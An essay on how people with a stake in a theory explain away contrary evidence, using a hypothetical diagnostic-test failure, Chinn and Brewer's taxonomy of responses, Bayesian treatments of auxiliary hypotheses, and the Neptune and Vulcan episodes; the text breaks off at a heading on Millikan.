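# How people with a stake in a theory explain away evidence against it

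## What counts as explaining evidence away

People explain evidence away when they accept an unwelcome finding but blame it on something other than the belief it appears to contradict. An economist whose forecast fails may accept the figures but blame an oil shock that nobody foresaw. A doctor may accept that a treatment did nothing in a trial but say that the patients received it too late. Philosophers of science have discussed such explanations since the early twentieth century, and psychologists have collected examples from schoolchildren, undergraduates and the history of science. People who stand to lose from a finding give both correct and incorrect explanations of this kind.

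Suppose a hypothetical firm sells a blood test for early kidney disease, claiming that a high level of a certain protein indicates the disease. A hospital tries the test on 200 people whose biopsies show the disease and 200 whose biopsies do not. It comes back positive for 100 people in each group, which is no better than chance.

The firm's core claim, the belief it wants to keep, is that its test detects the disease. This claim alone does not predict what the hospital will find. To predict that the test will come back positive for most of the 200 patients, the firm must also assume that the couriers kept the blood cold, that the biopsies sorted people correctly, and that the patients resemble those for whom it designed the test. Together, the core claim C and these auxiliary assumptions A₁, …, Aₙ imply the prediction P. The hospital found that P is false, so at least one of C, A₁, …, Aₙ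 is false, but the result does not show which. *The Role of Anomalous Data in Knowledge Acquisition*, by the educational researchers Chinn and Brewer (1993), traces this point to the philosophers Pierre Duhem and W. V. O. Quine: a hypothesis belongs to a network of beliefs, any of which might be the faulty one.

Suppose the firm replies that the blood sat in a warm van and the protein broke down. This is a saving caveat, because the firm accepts the hospital's figures but blames an auxiliary assumption and keeps its core claim. The firm is also an interested party, meaning someone who gains or loses money, standing, identity or a life's work depending on which answer prevails. In work by Mulkay and Gilbert, cited by Chinn and Brewer, scientists said that personal rivalry, emotional involvement, reputation and the fear of losing credit with grant agencies influence a scientist's commitment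 to a theory.

Motivated reasoning is reasoning in which the wish for a conclusion affects how a person seeks or weighs evidence. The social psychologist Ziva Kunda, whose 1990 review Chinn and Brewer draw on, concluded that people accept undesirable evidence when they cannot refute it, and that their own views about sound procedure limit what they can bring themselves to believe. If she is right, the firm's scientists could not dismiss the result without a credible fault to point to, such as the warm van, however badly they wanted the test to work. Still, none of these terms entails another. A statistician with no shares in the firm could notice the warm van, and the firm could mention it simply because the blood got warm.

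### Seven replies to the same trial

Chinn and Brewer call data anomalous when a person's theory cannot explain them. To learn why science lessons so often fail to dislodge pupils' mistaken ideas, they searched the history of science and classroom research for the ways people respond to such data, and identified seven. The responses differ in whether the person accepts the data as valid, whether they can explain that judgment, and whether they change the theory. The table applies this scheme to the firm.

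| Response | What the firm might reply | Accepts the figures? | Explains them? | Core claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | Nothing. The next brochure leaves the trial out. | No | No | Survives |
| Reject | "The hospital swapped the labels on the tubes, so the figures are wrong." | No | Yes | Survives |
| Exclude from the theory's domain | "We sell the test for people with symptoms. These people had none." | Yes, or takes no view | No | Survives |
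| Hold in abeyance | "We can't account for this yet. We expect to." | Yes | Not yet | Survives |
| Reinterpret | "The test was right. The patients it missed had recovered since their biopsies, and the healthy people it flagged have the disease too early for a biopsy to show." | Yes | Yes | Survives |
| Change something peripheral | "We thought the protein was stable in warm blood. It isn't, so we now require chilled samples." | Yes | Yes | Survives; an auxiliary belief changes |
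| Change the theory | "The test does not detect the disease." | Yes | Yes | Given up |

Exclusion, abeyance, reinterpretation and peripheral change can all accept the figures and still protect the theory, but they differ in how much they commit its defender to. The firm exposes itself to another trial by chilling its samples, whereas a promise to explain the figures some day would commit it to very little. An undergraduate in one of Chinn and Brewer's studies, faced with quantum experiments that conflicted with his belief in a world of definite objects, wrote, "Not sure--I'll tell you in 20 years." A reply like his amounts to confidence that some auxiliary assumption is at fault, without naming which one.

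The line between rejecting a result and explaining it away is less clear than it looks in the table. Chinn and Brewer describe a lesson in which a teacher dropped two blocks of different weights from about a metre to show pupils that heavy things do not fall faster. The blocks seemed to land together. Two pupils said that the heavier block had fallen faster, but by too little to see over so short a drop. Chinn and Brewer classify this as rejecting the data on grounds of method. But the pupils accepted what everyone had seen and disputed the assumption that one metre was far enough, which makes their answer a saving caveat. The classification depends on whether "the data" means the observation or the conclusion that the teacher drew from it. In the firm's case, the data are the hospital's figures, so someone who says that the figures are false rejects them, while someone who accepts the figures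 but says that the trial could not have shown the test working explains them away.

*Psychological Responses to Anomalous Data* (Chinn and Brewer, 1992) reports an early experiment on how often people give each reply. In it, 54 psychology undergraduates read that a meteor impact caused the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous period, which killed the dinosaurs. Some read five pages of varied evidence for the impact, and others read about a single piece. All of them then read about two findings that contradicted the theory and a rival theory that blamed volcanoes. For one of the findings, a scientist had concluded from a small laboratory model that an impact would have blocked all sunlight for 18 months and killed everything alive. Since life survived, the scientist argued, there could have been no impact.

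The students who had read the five pages still favored the meteor theory, rating their belief in it at 7.2 out of 10, against 4.3 for the volcano theory. Those who had read less came to favor the volcano theory, by 6.1 to 4.5. Of the 93 responses that Chinn and Brewer tallied, 52 rejected the evidence and 29 changed the theory. The other 12 were classed as abeyance or reinterpretation, and none as exclusion or ignoring. The tally had no category for peripheral change. So in this setting, people who disliked a finding mostly disputed it rather than accepting it with a caveat. Some of the rejections seem sensible. One student objected that a small rock in a laboratory is a poor stand-in for a planet with an atmosphere, spin and gravity.

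About two-thirds of the responses left the meteor theory standing, even though nobody's income or reputation depended on it. People protect even theories they read about within the same hour. A caveat alone is therefore weak evidence that a stake in the theory produced it.

Chinn and Brewer's own paper contains a small example of the behaviour they study. They had predicted that background knowledge would strongly affect how people responded to evidence, and they added useful facts to some of the texts to show this. The facts made almost no difference. Two students used them to reject the evidence and two used them to reinterpret it. Chinn and Brewer kept their hypothesis and suggested that the students had relied on what they already knew. They then acknowledged to the "alert reader" that they had just reinterpreted their own data. The students' written comments give this suggestion some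 support, since several students argued from facts that were not in the texts.

Six years later, Chinn and Brewer tested the list in *An Empirical-Test of a Taxonomy of Responses to Anomalous Data in Science* (1998). They report that their results generally supported the seven categories but obliged them to add an eighth, professing uncertainty about whether the data are valid. According to Corinne Zimmerman, who reviewed the research on scientific reasoning, the people tested were undergraduates, who responded to data contradicting theories about why the dinosaurs died out and whether they were warm-blooded. The answers included examples of all eight responses. If the firm gave the eighth, it would say, "The trial may be sound or it may not; we can't tell." This is easier than rejecting the trial, because the firm need not name a fault that somebody could check. The 1998 test gives good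 reason to think that the categories fit what people write, but it doesn't show how chief executives divide among the eight responses when a product is at risk.

### Denial, caution and insincerity

Denying a result outright also protects a theory, but the person who does so rejects the result itself. In another lesson that Chinn and Brewer describe, a teacher balanced two balls of steel wool and heated one of them. Most pupils expected the heated ball to become lighter. When it became heavier, several accused him of rigging the balance. *I Defy the Data*, an essay from an online forum on reasoning, recommends a bolder and more honest form of denial, in which someone who trusts a theory more than a single contrary experiment says so openly and thereby concedes that the two conflict. The essay rules out arguing later that they were compatible all along. The difference between denying a result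 and explaining it away matters in practice, because repeating the trial in the same way can settle the dispute if the firm denies the hospital's figures, but not if it blames the warm van and the same van is used again.

Ordinary scientific caution is harder to tell apart from explaining away. Richard Muller, a Berkeley physicist whom Chinn and Brewer quote, reckoned that a scientist who dismissed every claim of a great discovery would be right 95% of the time. That figure is an impression, not a count, but few working scientists would find it absurd. Looking for another cause behind a result may also be a normal part of reading data. In *Models of data*, Chinn and Brewer (2001) propose that a person evaluating a study builds a mental model of what happened in it and then tries to think of alternative causes. They tested predictions from this theory on undergraduates judging evidence from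 geology and paleontology. If the theory is right, a careful reader with no stake would also ask about the van. The cautious reader and the firm may use the same words, so we can't tell them apart by their words alone; they differ in what they would have said had the test passed.

A firm may not believe its own caveat. Its press office may blame warm blood while its laboratory director tells the board that the test is useless. The caveat is then a deception, not the result of wishful thinking, but the press release looks the same either way. Documents show what people said, to whom and when, but showing what they believed takes private messages from the same week, testimony under oath, or conduct that makes sense only if they held a particular belief. For example, a firm that blames heat probably believes its explanation if it then spends heavily on refrigerated vans, and probably doesn't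 if it keeps using the old ones, though thrift or confusion could also explain keeping them.

We also can't determine people's motives from their sincerity. Chinn and Brewer call a belief entrenched when a great deal of evidence supports it and it helps to explain many other things. They add that a belief can also become entrenched because it serves strong personal or social goals, as when a smoker believes that smoking will not harm his health. Beliefs entrenched in either way can be equally hard to change. If the firm's test had passed ten earlier trials and failed the eleventh, its scientists would have decent grounds for doubting the failure, but they would also have salaries to protect. Chinn and Brewer warn researchers to measure entrenchment separately from resistance to change. Otherwise, researchers would be arguing in a circle, using entrenchment to explain why a belief is hard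 to change when their only evidence of entrenchment is that the belief is hard to change. It is just as circular to infer a motive from a caveat and then use that motive to explain the caveat.

### What different evidence could establish

In a case history, one dated letter in which the firm accepts the figures and blames the van is enough to show that the pattern occurs. Case histories can't show how often it occurs, because historians choose interesting cases, and Chinn and Brewer chose theirs to illustrate categories. The findings also vary with the cases chosen. Trickett, Trafton and Schunn describe the historical findings as mixed, since Kulkarni and Simon found famous scientists who treated a surprising result as a lead worth following, while Chinn and Brewer found responses ranging from changing the theory to ignoring the anomaly completely.

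To measure how often people explain evidence away, a researcher has to choose whom to study before knowing how they will respond. For example, the researcher could take every firm whose diagnostic test failed a trial in a given year and classify each firm's response. The count would have to include firms that said nothing, since silence may also be a response, and a collection of press statements would omit them.

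Testing whether the stake causes the caveat requires comparing readers who have a stake with readers who don't. The firm and a university laboratory could read the same trial, and the firm might raise the warm van more often. But the firm has handled thousands of samples and may know more about how the protein behaves. Experimenters avoid this problem by assigning the stake at random, so that readers with and without a stake start with the same knowledge on average. The assigned stakes are less realistic, though, because an experimenter can give a student a few pounds' interest in an answer but not twenty years of work on it.

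None of this directly shows whether the caveat was wrong. To find out, the hospital has to repeat the trial with chilled blood. If the test now detects 180 of the 200 patients and clears nearly all the healthy people, the firm was right that heat in the van had spoiled the samples, whatever its reasons for raising the issue. If the test is again positive for 100 people in each group, heat was not the problem, though the firm's scientists may have sincerely believed it was.

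## When a caveat that saves a theory is reasonable

Nobody will know whether heat spoiled the samples until the hospital repeats its trial with chilled blood, and in the meantime doctors have to decide how far to trust the firm's test. Philosophers of science first tried rules that allow some saving caveats and forbid others, but every rule they proposed has met serious objections. A later approach uses probability to calculate how far confidence in the core claim should fall. On that approach, a caveat can be reasonable even when the person offering it badly wants it to be true, but accepting it should almost always still leave us less confident in the core claim.

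### Duhem, Popper and Lakatos

Duhem argued that a failed prediction doesn't show which belief is at fault, but he applied this only to theoretical physics. The psychologist Gershman (2018) explains in *How to never be wrong* that Quine extended the point to every belief, including those of mathematics and logic. The firm's failed trial rules out only the combination of its core claim, that the test works, and its assumption that the blood stayed cold. It could be that the test works but the blood got warm, that the blood stayed cold but the test doesn't work, or that the blood got warm and the test doesn't work.

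The argument lets a competitor blame the test just as it lets the firm blame the van. It also leaves open whether further work could locate the fault. *Corroboration and auxiliary hypotheses* (2010) defends Popper's approach to science by arguing that scientists can test auxiliary assumptions too, and can let the results guide them. Gershman recounts a case from the 1920s in which James Chadwick did something like this. Pettersson's assistants had reported flashes on a screen, which indicated that bombarded material was giving off charged particles, while Ernest Rutherford's assistants had seen none. Chadwick showed that the fault lay in the counting, because Pettersson's assistants reported flashes at the same rate even when no particles could have been there.

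Dethier (2019), in *How to do Things With Theory*, treats an auxiliary assumption as a tool that is reliable or unreliable for a particular job, rather than as a premise that is true or false, as Duhem does. If the firm's instructions allow up to 8°C and the van reached 9°C, the assumption that the blood stayed within limits was false. But one extra degree may not have affected the protein, so the firm needs to identify a fault that could have caused the failure.

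Karl Popper held that a scientific theory must rule out some events, and that scientists should give it up if one of them happens. He wrote that adding an assumption to escape refutation saves the theory "only at the price of destroying, or at least lowering, its scientific status." Physicists once thought that light travelled through a medium called the ether. When Michelson and Morley's experiments appeared to contradict the ether theory, FitzGerald and Lorentz proposed that the ether had electrical effects of exactly the right size to produce those results. Popper complained that this merely restored agreement between theory and experiment.

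A total ban on added assumptions would be unworkable if Duhem is right. In *The Hypothesis That Saves the Day*, the philosopher Boudry (2013) describes the milder rule that Popper's followers adopted, as did Popper in his more cautious moments. They allowed an added assumption if scientists could test it independently and if it did not reduce what the theory ruled out. Otherwise they called it ad hoc, meaning roughly that it was introduced only to explain away one failed prediction, with no independent support and no new testable consequence. The warm van explanation passes because a temperature log could confirm or refute it. If the firm instead said that the hospital's patients had unusual blood, but could not say how to recognise such blood, that claim would fail.

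Boudry collects several objections to the milder rule. Adolf Grünbaum pointed out that an assumption nobody can test today may become testable when techniques improve. Bamford found episodes of real progress in which an added assumption did not increase what the theory ruled out. He also doubted that anyone could make sense of an assumption with no testable consequence except the observation it was meant to explain. And even if a caveat fails Popper's rule and gives the doctors nothing to investigate, it may still be true. For example, the van may have been warm on a day when the driver kept no log.

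Imre Lakatos replied that every research programme has a hard core, which its scientists protect, and a belt of auxiliary assumptions, which they adjust when predictions fail. On his view, nobody can fault the firm merely for defending its test. He thought critics should judge the whole series of adjustments by whether it led to new predictions, some of which came true. For example, astronomers blamed an unseen planet for Uranus's irregular orbit and then found Neptune. If the firm chilled its samples and correctly predicted that the test would then pass, its programme would be progressing. If it blamed the van for one failure, the biopsies for the next and the patients' diet for the one after, and none of these explanations helped it predict a result, its programme would be degenerating.

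It is hard to know when to stop defending a theory. A research programme that has only accommodated failures for ten years may still produce a striking prediction in the eleventh. Boudry concedes that disputes over phlogiston, phrenology and the steady-state universe had no clear point at which defending the theory stopped being rational, and that people often recognise the crucial experiment only in retrospect. Doctors who must choose a test next month can't wait for hindsight. Philosophers also disagree about whether ad hoc changes are a fault. Laudan suggested that a theory's capacity for them counts in its favour, while Leplin objected only to those that complicate the theory more than they improve its fit with the data.

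Boudry starts with cases that almost everyone recognises as bad. Some parapsychologists, who study claimed powers such as telepathy, have explained failed experiments by saying that sceptical observers give off a negative force that cancels the power. Others have said that errors in an experiment's method stimulate the power, which would explain why careless experiments succeed more often. Together, these assumptions account for the results we would expect if the power did not exist. Boudry objects that nothing limits their use, so they could explain away any failure, and that believers tend to forget them when the results are good. He gives the example of an astrologer who, after a failed forecast, says that the stars at conception matter as well as those at birth, but who never mentioned conception while his forecasts were succeeding.

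Some theories supply excuses for their own failures. If a healer judges whether she performed a ritual correctly partly by whether the patient recovers, she will take a patient's continued illness as a sign that she made a mistake, not as evidence against the ritual. Grünbaum wanted critics to judge a theory separately from the conduct of its defenders. On his view, Freud's theory could be falsifiable even if Freudians refused to accept that anything had falsified it. Boudry replies that this separation fails when the theory itself generates the excuses, which seems right in the healer's case.

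Boudry is more lenient about motives than his title suggests. He says that wanting to save a theory does not make a caveat wrong, but that it is a fair reason for suspicion, because someone desperate to save a theory is more likely to give a biased answer than someone with no stake in it. If we can see no good reason for the caveat, he thinks we may "safely conclude" that it is wishful thinking. That goes too far, because the undergraduates Chinn and Brewer studied protected a theory in which they had no stake.

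### What a failed prediction should cost

Suppose that before the trial the doctors were 90% confident that the test works, so P(T) = 0.9, and 60% confident that the blood would stay cold, so P(A) = 0.6. Suppose also that T and A are independent, meaning that learning whether one is true wouldn't change the doctors' confidence in the other. If T and A are both true, the failure can't happen. In each of the other three cases, the failure has the same probability, c.

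If the test works, it can fail the trial only when the blood gets warm. If it doesn't work, the temperature makes no difference. Therefore:

P(failure | T) = (1 − P(A)) × c

P(failure | not T) = c

By Bayes's theorem, the doctors should multiply their odds on T by the first of these divided by the second. The c cancels:

new odds on T = old odds on T × (1 − P(A))

The old odds on T were 0.9 to 0.1, or 9 to 1. Multiplying by 0.4 gives 3.6 to 1, a probability of 3.6/4.6, or 0.78. Similarly, A's odds of 1.5 to 1 are multiplied by 1 − P(T), or 0.1, which gives a probability of 0.13. So the doctors should now think that the van was probably warm and that the test probably works. A doctor who had been 95% sure that the van stayed cold would now give T a probability of only 0.31.

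Gershman stresses that someone who shifts blame like this need not be using motivated reasoning. The doctors mostly blame the assumption because they trusted it less than the core claim to begin with, and a doctor with no shares in the firm should do the same. But the core claim still loses some probability whenever P(A) is above zero.

The losses add up if the firm keeps needing new excuses. Suppose two more trials fail, and each time the firm blames an assumption unrelated to the earlier failures, which the doctors had also put at 0.6.

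| Failed trials | Odds on T | Probability of T |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 to 1 | 0.90 |
| One | 3.6 to 1 | 0.78 |
| Two | 1.44 to 1 | 0.59 |
| Three | 0.58 to 1 | 0.37 |

The result is different if the same van carries the blood to all three trials. After the first failure, the three surviving combinations predict further failures equally well, so the probability of T stays at 0.78 however many trials fail. When one excuse covers every case, only the first failure counts against the theory. This is why blaming failures on a sceptic in the room is so useful to a parapsychologist.

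The formula comes from the philosopher Michael Strevens. In *The Bayesian Treatment of Auxiliary Hypotheses* (2001), he argued that the standard Bayesian account of how to distribute blame begs the question against people who think the problem has no solution, and offered another. In his version, the failure bears on T only by showing that T and A are not both true. Gershman uses it in this form:

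P(T | failure) = P(T) × (1 − P(A | T)) / (1 − P(A | T) × P(T))

Here P(A | T) is the probability of the auxiliary assumption for someone who takes the core claim to be true. When T and A are independent, it equals P(A), and the doctors' numbers give 0.36/0.46, or 0.78, as before. Otherwise it can be much lower. A believer in telepathy may hold that if the power exists, sceptical observers nearly always suppress it. If P(A | T) is 0.05 for each experiment, this believer could start with a 0.9 probability that telepathy exists, watch three separate experiments fail, and still have a probability of 0.89. This is consistent with the arithmetic. But the believer must also accept that successful experiments are very weak evidence for telepathy, since on this view the power would hardly ever produce one.

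The formula also requires that warm blood would produce the failure as reliably as a worthless test would. Gershman calls this the consistency assumption, and argues that people tend to reason as if it held because they consider few alternative explanations and expect each to produce its effects almost always. In one experiment he cites, four-year-olds who saw a cause work only some of the time inferred that something hidden was blocking it. The assumption is doubtful in the firm's case. A high level of the protein is supposed to indicate disease, so if heat broke the protein down, the test should have missed sick patients. Heat does not obviously explain why the test also flagged 100 healthy people, unless fragments of the protein set it off. If warm blood were half as likely as a worthless test to produce the hospital's figures, the doctors would multiply the odds by 0.2 instead of 0.4,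 and T would fall to 0.64.

On this account, Gershman says, "ad hoc" is only a label for an assumption that was improbable beforehand and fits the result very well. Anyone can invent an assumption that fits, so whether it is reasonable depends almost entirely on how probable it was before the result. Critics object that the calculation can't establish that probability. Mayo, in *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*, argues that the Bayesian approach does not show scientists which hypothesis to blame, though they often work it out. Chadwick's check supports her, since he settled the dispute by testing the assistants, without anyone having to agree on a starting probability. The calculation does let people check whether their beliefs after a result are consistent with what they believed before it.

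Gershman does not claim to have shown that people reason this way. Testing that would require measuring which hypotheses people consider and how probable they find them, and he says nobody has yet done this systematically. He does describe an experiment he ran with Dorfman and others, in which people played prospectors choosing between two mines. Some knew that a tycoon sometimes secretly replaced a mine's contents with gold, and others knew that a bandit sometimes replaced them with rocks. Those who could blame a bandit learned less from finding rocks, as the account predicts. But the tycoon and bandit stories did not explain everything the participants did, because they also had an overall bias toward learning from good outcomes, which Gershman thinks may reflect their dispositions.

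The calculation exposes a mistake that is easy to make without noticing, which is to count the same failure twice. After the failure, the firm's director correctly concludes that the blood probably got warm. He puts the chance that it stayed cold at 0.1 and reasons that a trial with warm blood is almost no evidence about the test. He then multiplies the original odds by 0.9 and gets 8.1 to 1, which leaves the probability of T at 0.89. But he lowered P(A) to 0.1 only because the trial failed, so he can't use that lower figure to discount the failure. His answer would be right only if he had put P(A) at 0.1 before the trial. The right answer is still 0.78. He may say that the van was probably warm, but he may not conclude that the failure barely counts against his test.

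### Three tests of a caveat

The director's mistake suggests a prior-commitment test, which checks whether he doubted the auxiliary assumption as much before the result as after it. The firm passes if last year's instructions warned that heat destroys the protein, or if it asked the hospital before the result to put a thermometer in the van. It does badly if its brochure promised that samples would survive a day at room temperature.

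Checking whether a caveat was stated in advance can mislead in both directions. People often notice a real fault only because something has gone wrong, so they have no earlier record of doubt. If the firm's instructions don't mention the courier van, that doesn't show the firm thought it was safe, since nobody may have considered it. An outsider could then estimate how often courier vans overheat and use that figure in place of the firm's estimate. But a firm could also fill its instructions with forty warnings so that it has one ready for any failure.

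To answer the forty warnings, we can apply the symmetry test and ask whether the firm would have raised the same caveat against a welcome result of equal quality. A doubt that weakens the evidence from a failure should also weaken the evidence from a success. Suppose T and A together guarantee a pass, and the other three combinations make a pass or a failure equally likely. A pass then raises the probability of T from 0.90 to 0.94 if P(A) is 0.6, but only to 0.91 if P(A) is 0.1. A firm that trusts the van after a pass (P(A) = 0.6) and doubts it after a failure (P(A) = 0.1) ends up at either 0.94 or 0.89. Weighted by how likely each outcome was, these average about 0.92, so the firm could expect to become more confident simply by holding the trial. If it kept P(A) at 0.6 throughout, the average would be 0.90, which is where it started.

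We can't observe what the firm would have said if the trial had gone well. The best substitute is to see whether it checked the vans after the ten trials that it passed. Even if it didn't, the caveat may be innocent. If warm blood can make a good test fail but can't make a bad one pass, a pass is evidence that the blood was cold, so the firm has less reason to ask about the van. The symmetry test works best for faults that could have pushed the result either way, such as a badly chosen group of patients.

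Popper and Lakatos both wanted a rescue to make new predictions that could be checked. The independent-check test keeps this requirement, so the caveat must predict something else that a person can look up or measure. In the doctors' calculation, if a log showed that the blood got warm, T would return to 0.90, because the trial would then provide no evidence about the test. If the log showed that the blood stayed cold, T would fall to zero. The hospital could also repeat the trial with enough ice that the doctors are 95% sure the blood stayed cold. If the test failed again, T would drop from 0.78 to 0.15.

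A caveat can be reasonable before there is any way to check it. When Galileo reported mountains on the moon, his critics questioned the telescope, a new instrument based on unfamiliar optical theory. As Gershman notes, many of the other telescopes available in 1610 were too poor to show the same details. The critics were wrong about the moon, but their doubt was fair at the time. A caveat can also be confirmed and still not explain the result, as Dethier's point about tools implies. For example, the log may show that the sample reached 9°C, but that doesn't explain the result if the protein survives at 20°C.

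### Can it be rational to look harder at unwelcome evidence?

The symmetry test assumes that people should treat welcome and unwelcome results alike. The philosopher Thomas Kelly questions this in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008). He considers experiments in which people who disagreed about the death penalty read the same mixed evidence and moved further apart. Drawing on reports of those experiments, he says that participants paid more attention to unwelcome studies than to welcome ones and found real faults in the unwelcome ones.

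Kelly compares two imaginary versions of Cebes, a character in Plato's *Phaedo* who doubts that the soul is immortal. Socrates gives him an argument that it is. The first Cebes reasons that the conclusion is false, so the argument must contain an error somewhere. The second suspects an error, studies the argument closely and finds that a word changes its meaning halfway through. Kelly thinks that the first Cebes is usually unreasonable and the second is not. The second found the error because he disliked the conclusion, but he rejects the argument because of the error, which would be just as real if an admirer of Socrates had found it. By the same reasoning, a chemist at the firm who finds a broken refrigeration unit has learned something about the van, whatever made her look.

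Kelly makes a similar case for seeking other explanations of an unwelcome result. How strongly evidence supports a hypothesis depends partly on which rival explanations a person knows about. Scientists spend far more effort on observations that their theories can't explain than on observations that their theories can explain, and Kelly doubts that this makes them unreasonable. He leaves open whether the practice is as reasonable for an individual as it is for a mature science.

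An obvious objection is that people's final beliefs will depend on the order in which they read the evidence. Someone who first reads a study in favour of the death penalty will look for faults in the study against it, and someone who reads them in the opposite order will do the reverse. Kelly accepts that order should not affect what it is reasonable to believe given the same total evidence. But he argues that these two readers no longer have the same total evidence, because each knows about faults and rival explanations that the other has missed.

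Kelly attaches a condition to that answer, and it matters more for interested parties. He says that people who learn that they have scrutinised evidence unevenly should become less confident in the beliefs this has favoured. He imagines a listener who hears about a man called Leopold only from an informant who passes on the bad news and withholds the good. The listener can reasonably think badly of Leopold until he discovers what the informant has been doing. The chemist who spent three weeks on the failed trial and ten minutes on each successful one has collected faults much as the informant selected bad news. She may keep her finding about the refrigeration unit, but she should also suspect that the successful trials had faults she never looked for.

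Lord, Ross and Lepper, who ran the original death-penalty experiment, were more permissive and thought it reasonable to give more credit to studies that agree with a well-supported belief. Kelly replies that this again makes the order of the evidence matter. A small calculation suggests that both sides are partly right. Suppose a reader starts undecided and thinks that each of two studies has a 60% chance of being sound. A sound study finds the truth, and an unsound one is equally likely to find either answer. The first study finds that the death penalty deters murder, and her confidence in deterrence rises to 80%. The second finds that it doesn't. She is right to discount the second study, whose chance of being sound falls to 37.5%. But its result also lowers the first study's chance of being sound to 37.5%, and she ends up undecided, as she would have in the other order. Discounting an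 unwelcome study is reasonable as long as the reader then discounts the welcome one too.

Kelly separates the question of how closely to examine a study from the question of what to believe afterwards. How long to spend on a study is a practical matter and may depend on whether one has a plane to catch. *Virtuous and Vicious Selective Scrutiny* (2021) takes his view to imply that selective scrutiny is itself a rational practice. Shaffer (2019) relies on a related distinction in *Explaining Evidence Denial as Motivated Pragmatically Rational Epistemic Irrationality*. He imagines a woman who refuses to give up her belief that vaccines cause autism, partly because she values belonging to a community that shares it. Her refusal may serve her interests and still be an irrational response to the evidence, and Shaffer expects her to change her mind only when the belief no longer serves those interests.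 A chief executive who protects his share price with a bad caveat might also be rational in this practical sense, but that does not help the doctors.

Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) showed that people who see the same evidence can come to disagree more, even when they follow the rules of probability exactly. Gershman explains how this could apply to the death penalty. A supporter who suspects researchers of distorting their findings reads that the death penalty does not deter murder. She becomes more suspicious of the researchers, and therefore more confident that it does deter murder. *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* shows more generally that ideally rational people can polarize even with an endless supply of shared evidence. So growing disagreement alone doesn't prove that anyone has reasoned badly.

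An unfavourable study can raise the supporter's confidence in deterrence only if she thinks such a study was more likely to appear if deterrence is real than if it is not. If the study could only have come out for or against, a favourable result would then have had to lower her confidence, which few supporters would accept. Someone who would have taken either result as encouragement is doing what the firm does when it trusts the van only after a pass.

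The philosopher Kevin Dorst draws on this requirement in *Rational Polarization* (2023). On standard Bayesian assumptions, a rational person can't expect new evidence to shift her opinion in a particular direction, because if she did, she should already have shifted it. Yet people can often predict such shifts. Dorst could predict that a book by Steven Pinker would make him more optimistic about the economic system and that one by Thomas Piketty would make him less so. Dorst argues that the model of Jern and colleagues doesn't make such shifts rational, because the people in it can't predict which way their opinions will shift.

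Dorst's own explanation relies on ambiguous evidence, which he illustrates with a word puzzle. A solver sees some letters with gaps between them and has to say whether any word fits. She knows the answer if she finds a word, but if she doesn't, she can't tell whether there is none or she has missed it, so Dorst thinks she should stay near 50%. Over many puzzles, her average confidence that a word fits will therefore rise, even though each attempt can be expected to make her more accurate. Looking for flaws in an opponent's argument is similar, because finding a flaw is clear evidence and finding none is ambiguous. If prior beliefs make flaws easier to spot in the other side's arguments, reasonable people may come to disagree more, even though each step seemed likely to bring them closer to the truth.

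The argument depends on how much a failed search should count. Suppose that half the puzzles have a solution and that the solver finds half of the solutions. On the standard account, when she finds nothing, her confidence that the puzzle has a solution should drop from 50% to about 33%, which keeps her average confidence across all the puzzles at 50%. If she drops only to 45%, the average rises to 59%. Dorst claims that she may not be able to know how far to drop. That is plausible for a beginner, but less so for a chemist who has reviewed a hundred trials and knows roughly how often she finds a fault when there is one. If she spends three weeks looking for faults in the hospital's trial and finds none, she should be more confident in the trial than when she began, and less confident in her firm's test.

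## Case histories of scientists who kept their theories

In the nineteenth century, astronomers found that first Uranus and then Mercury departed from the path predicted by Newton's law of gravity. Both times, they accepted the measurements but kept the law, and proposed that an unseen planet was responsible. They were right about Uranus but wrong about Mercury, and they could only find out by looking for the planets.

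### Neptune and Vulcan

William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781, and astronomers soon realised that earlier observers had recorded it as a star. When Alexis Bouvard published tables of its motion in 1821, he could not fit one orbit to both the old sightings and the new ones. He left out the old ones and let later astronomers decide whether they were inaccurate or whether something unknown had disturbed the planet. Uranus then drifted from the positions in his tables, and by the mid-1840s the difference was about two minutes of arc, roughly a fifteenth of the width of the full moon.

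George Airy, the Astronomer Royal, wondered whether gravity weakened with distance exactly as Newton had said. Urbain Le Verrier in Paris and John Couch Adams in Cambridge assumed that it did, and each calculated where an unseen planet would have to be. Le Verrier's letter reached the Berlin observatory on 23 September 1846, and that night Johann Galle and Heinrich d'Arrest found Neptune within a degree of his predicted position. Le Verrier had some luck, because he had made the orbit about a fifth too large and the planet about twice as heavy as it is, but these errors had little effect on its predicted direction in the 1840s.

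In 1859 Le Verrier reported a similar problem with Mercury. The point of its orbit closest to the Sun was advancing by 38 seconds of arc per century more than the pull of the known planets could explain. He proposed a planet, or a swarm of small bodies, even closer to the Sun. A country doctor named Lescarbault wrote to say he had seen a black dot cross the Sun that March. Le Verrier visited him, questioned him and believed him, and the planet became known as Vulcan. Emmanuel Liais, who had been observing the Sun from Brazil at the time, said there had been no dot. Le Verrier predicted that Vulcan might cross the Sun in March 1877, but observers saw nothing. Le Verrier died that September, still believing in Vulcan.

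Le Verrier had better grounds for his second planet than for his first, because by 1859 the method had worked once. Some invented numbers show why keeping Newton's law was reasonable then and harder to justify later. Suppose an astronomer is 99.9% confident in the law and, independently, gives one chance in ten that enough unseen matter circles near the Sun to explain Mercury's drift. On Strevens's formula, the drift cuts the odds on the law from 999 to 1 to about 100 to 1, leaving it 99% probable. If astronomers then carry out a search that would find such matter 99 times in 100, and find none, the odds drop to about 1.1 to 1.

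Searches for Vulcan, the planet Le Verrier had proposed to explain Mercury's orbit, did not settle the matter, and astronomers kept adjusting their explanations. Two Americans reported seeing Vulcan during the eclipse of 1878, but other astronomers could not confirm the sightings. Photographs that the Lick Observatory took at eclipses between 1901 and 1908 showed no planet of the kind Le Verrier needed. Asaph Hall had meanwhile suggested changing the exponent in Newton's law from 2 to 2.00000016, which would have accounted for Mercury's orbit, but Ernest Brown's calculations of the Moon's motion ruled that out. In 1906 Hugo von Seeliger proposed that the missing mass was in the thin dust around the Sun, where no telescope could pick it out as a planet. Le Verrier had put the unexplained shift in Mercury's orbit at 38 seconds of arc per century, and Simon Newcomb had since corrected it to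 43. Einstein's general theory of relativity ended the search in November 1915 by giving 43 without any new matter.

Astronomers used the caveat a third time when small errors seemed to remain in the orbit of Uranus after they had allowed for Neptune. Percival Lowell blamed them on an unseen "Planet X". Clyde Tombaugh found Pluto in 1930 while searching for this planet, but Pluto was far too light to cause the errors. In 1993 Myles Standish showed that they disappeared once he used the mass of Neptune measured by Voyager 2, so they came from neither a missing planet nor a fault in the law of gravity.

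### Millikan and the light quantum

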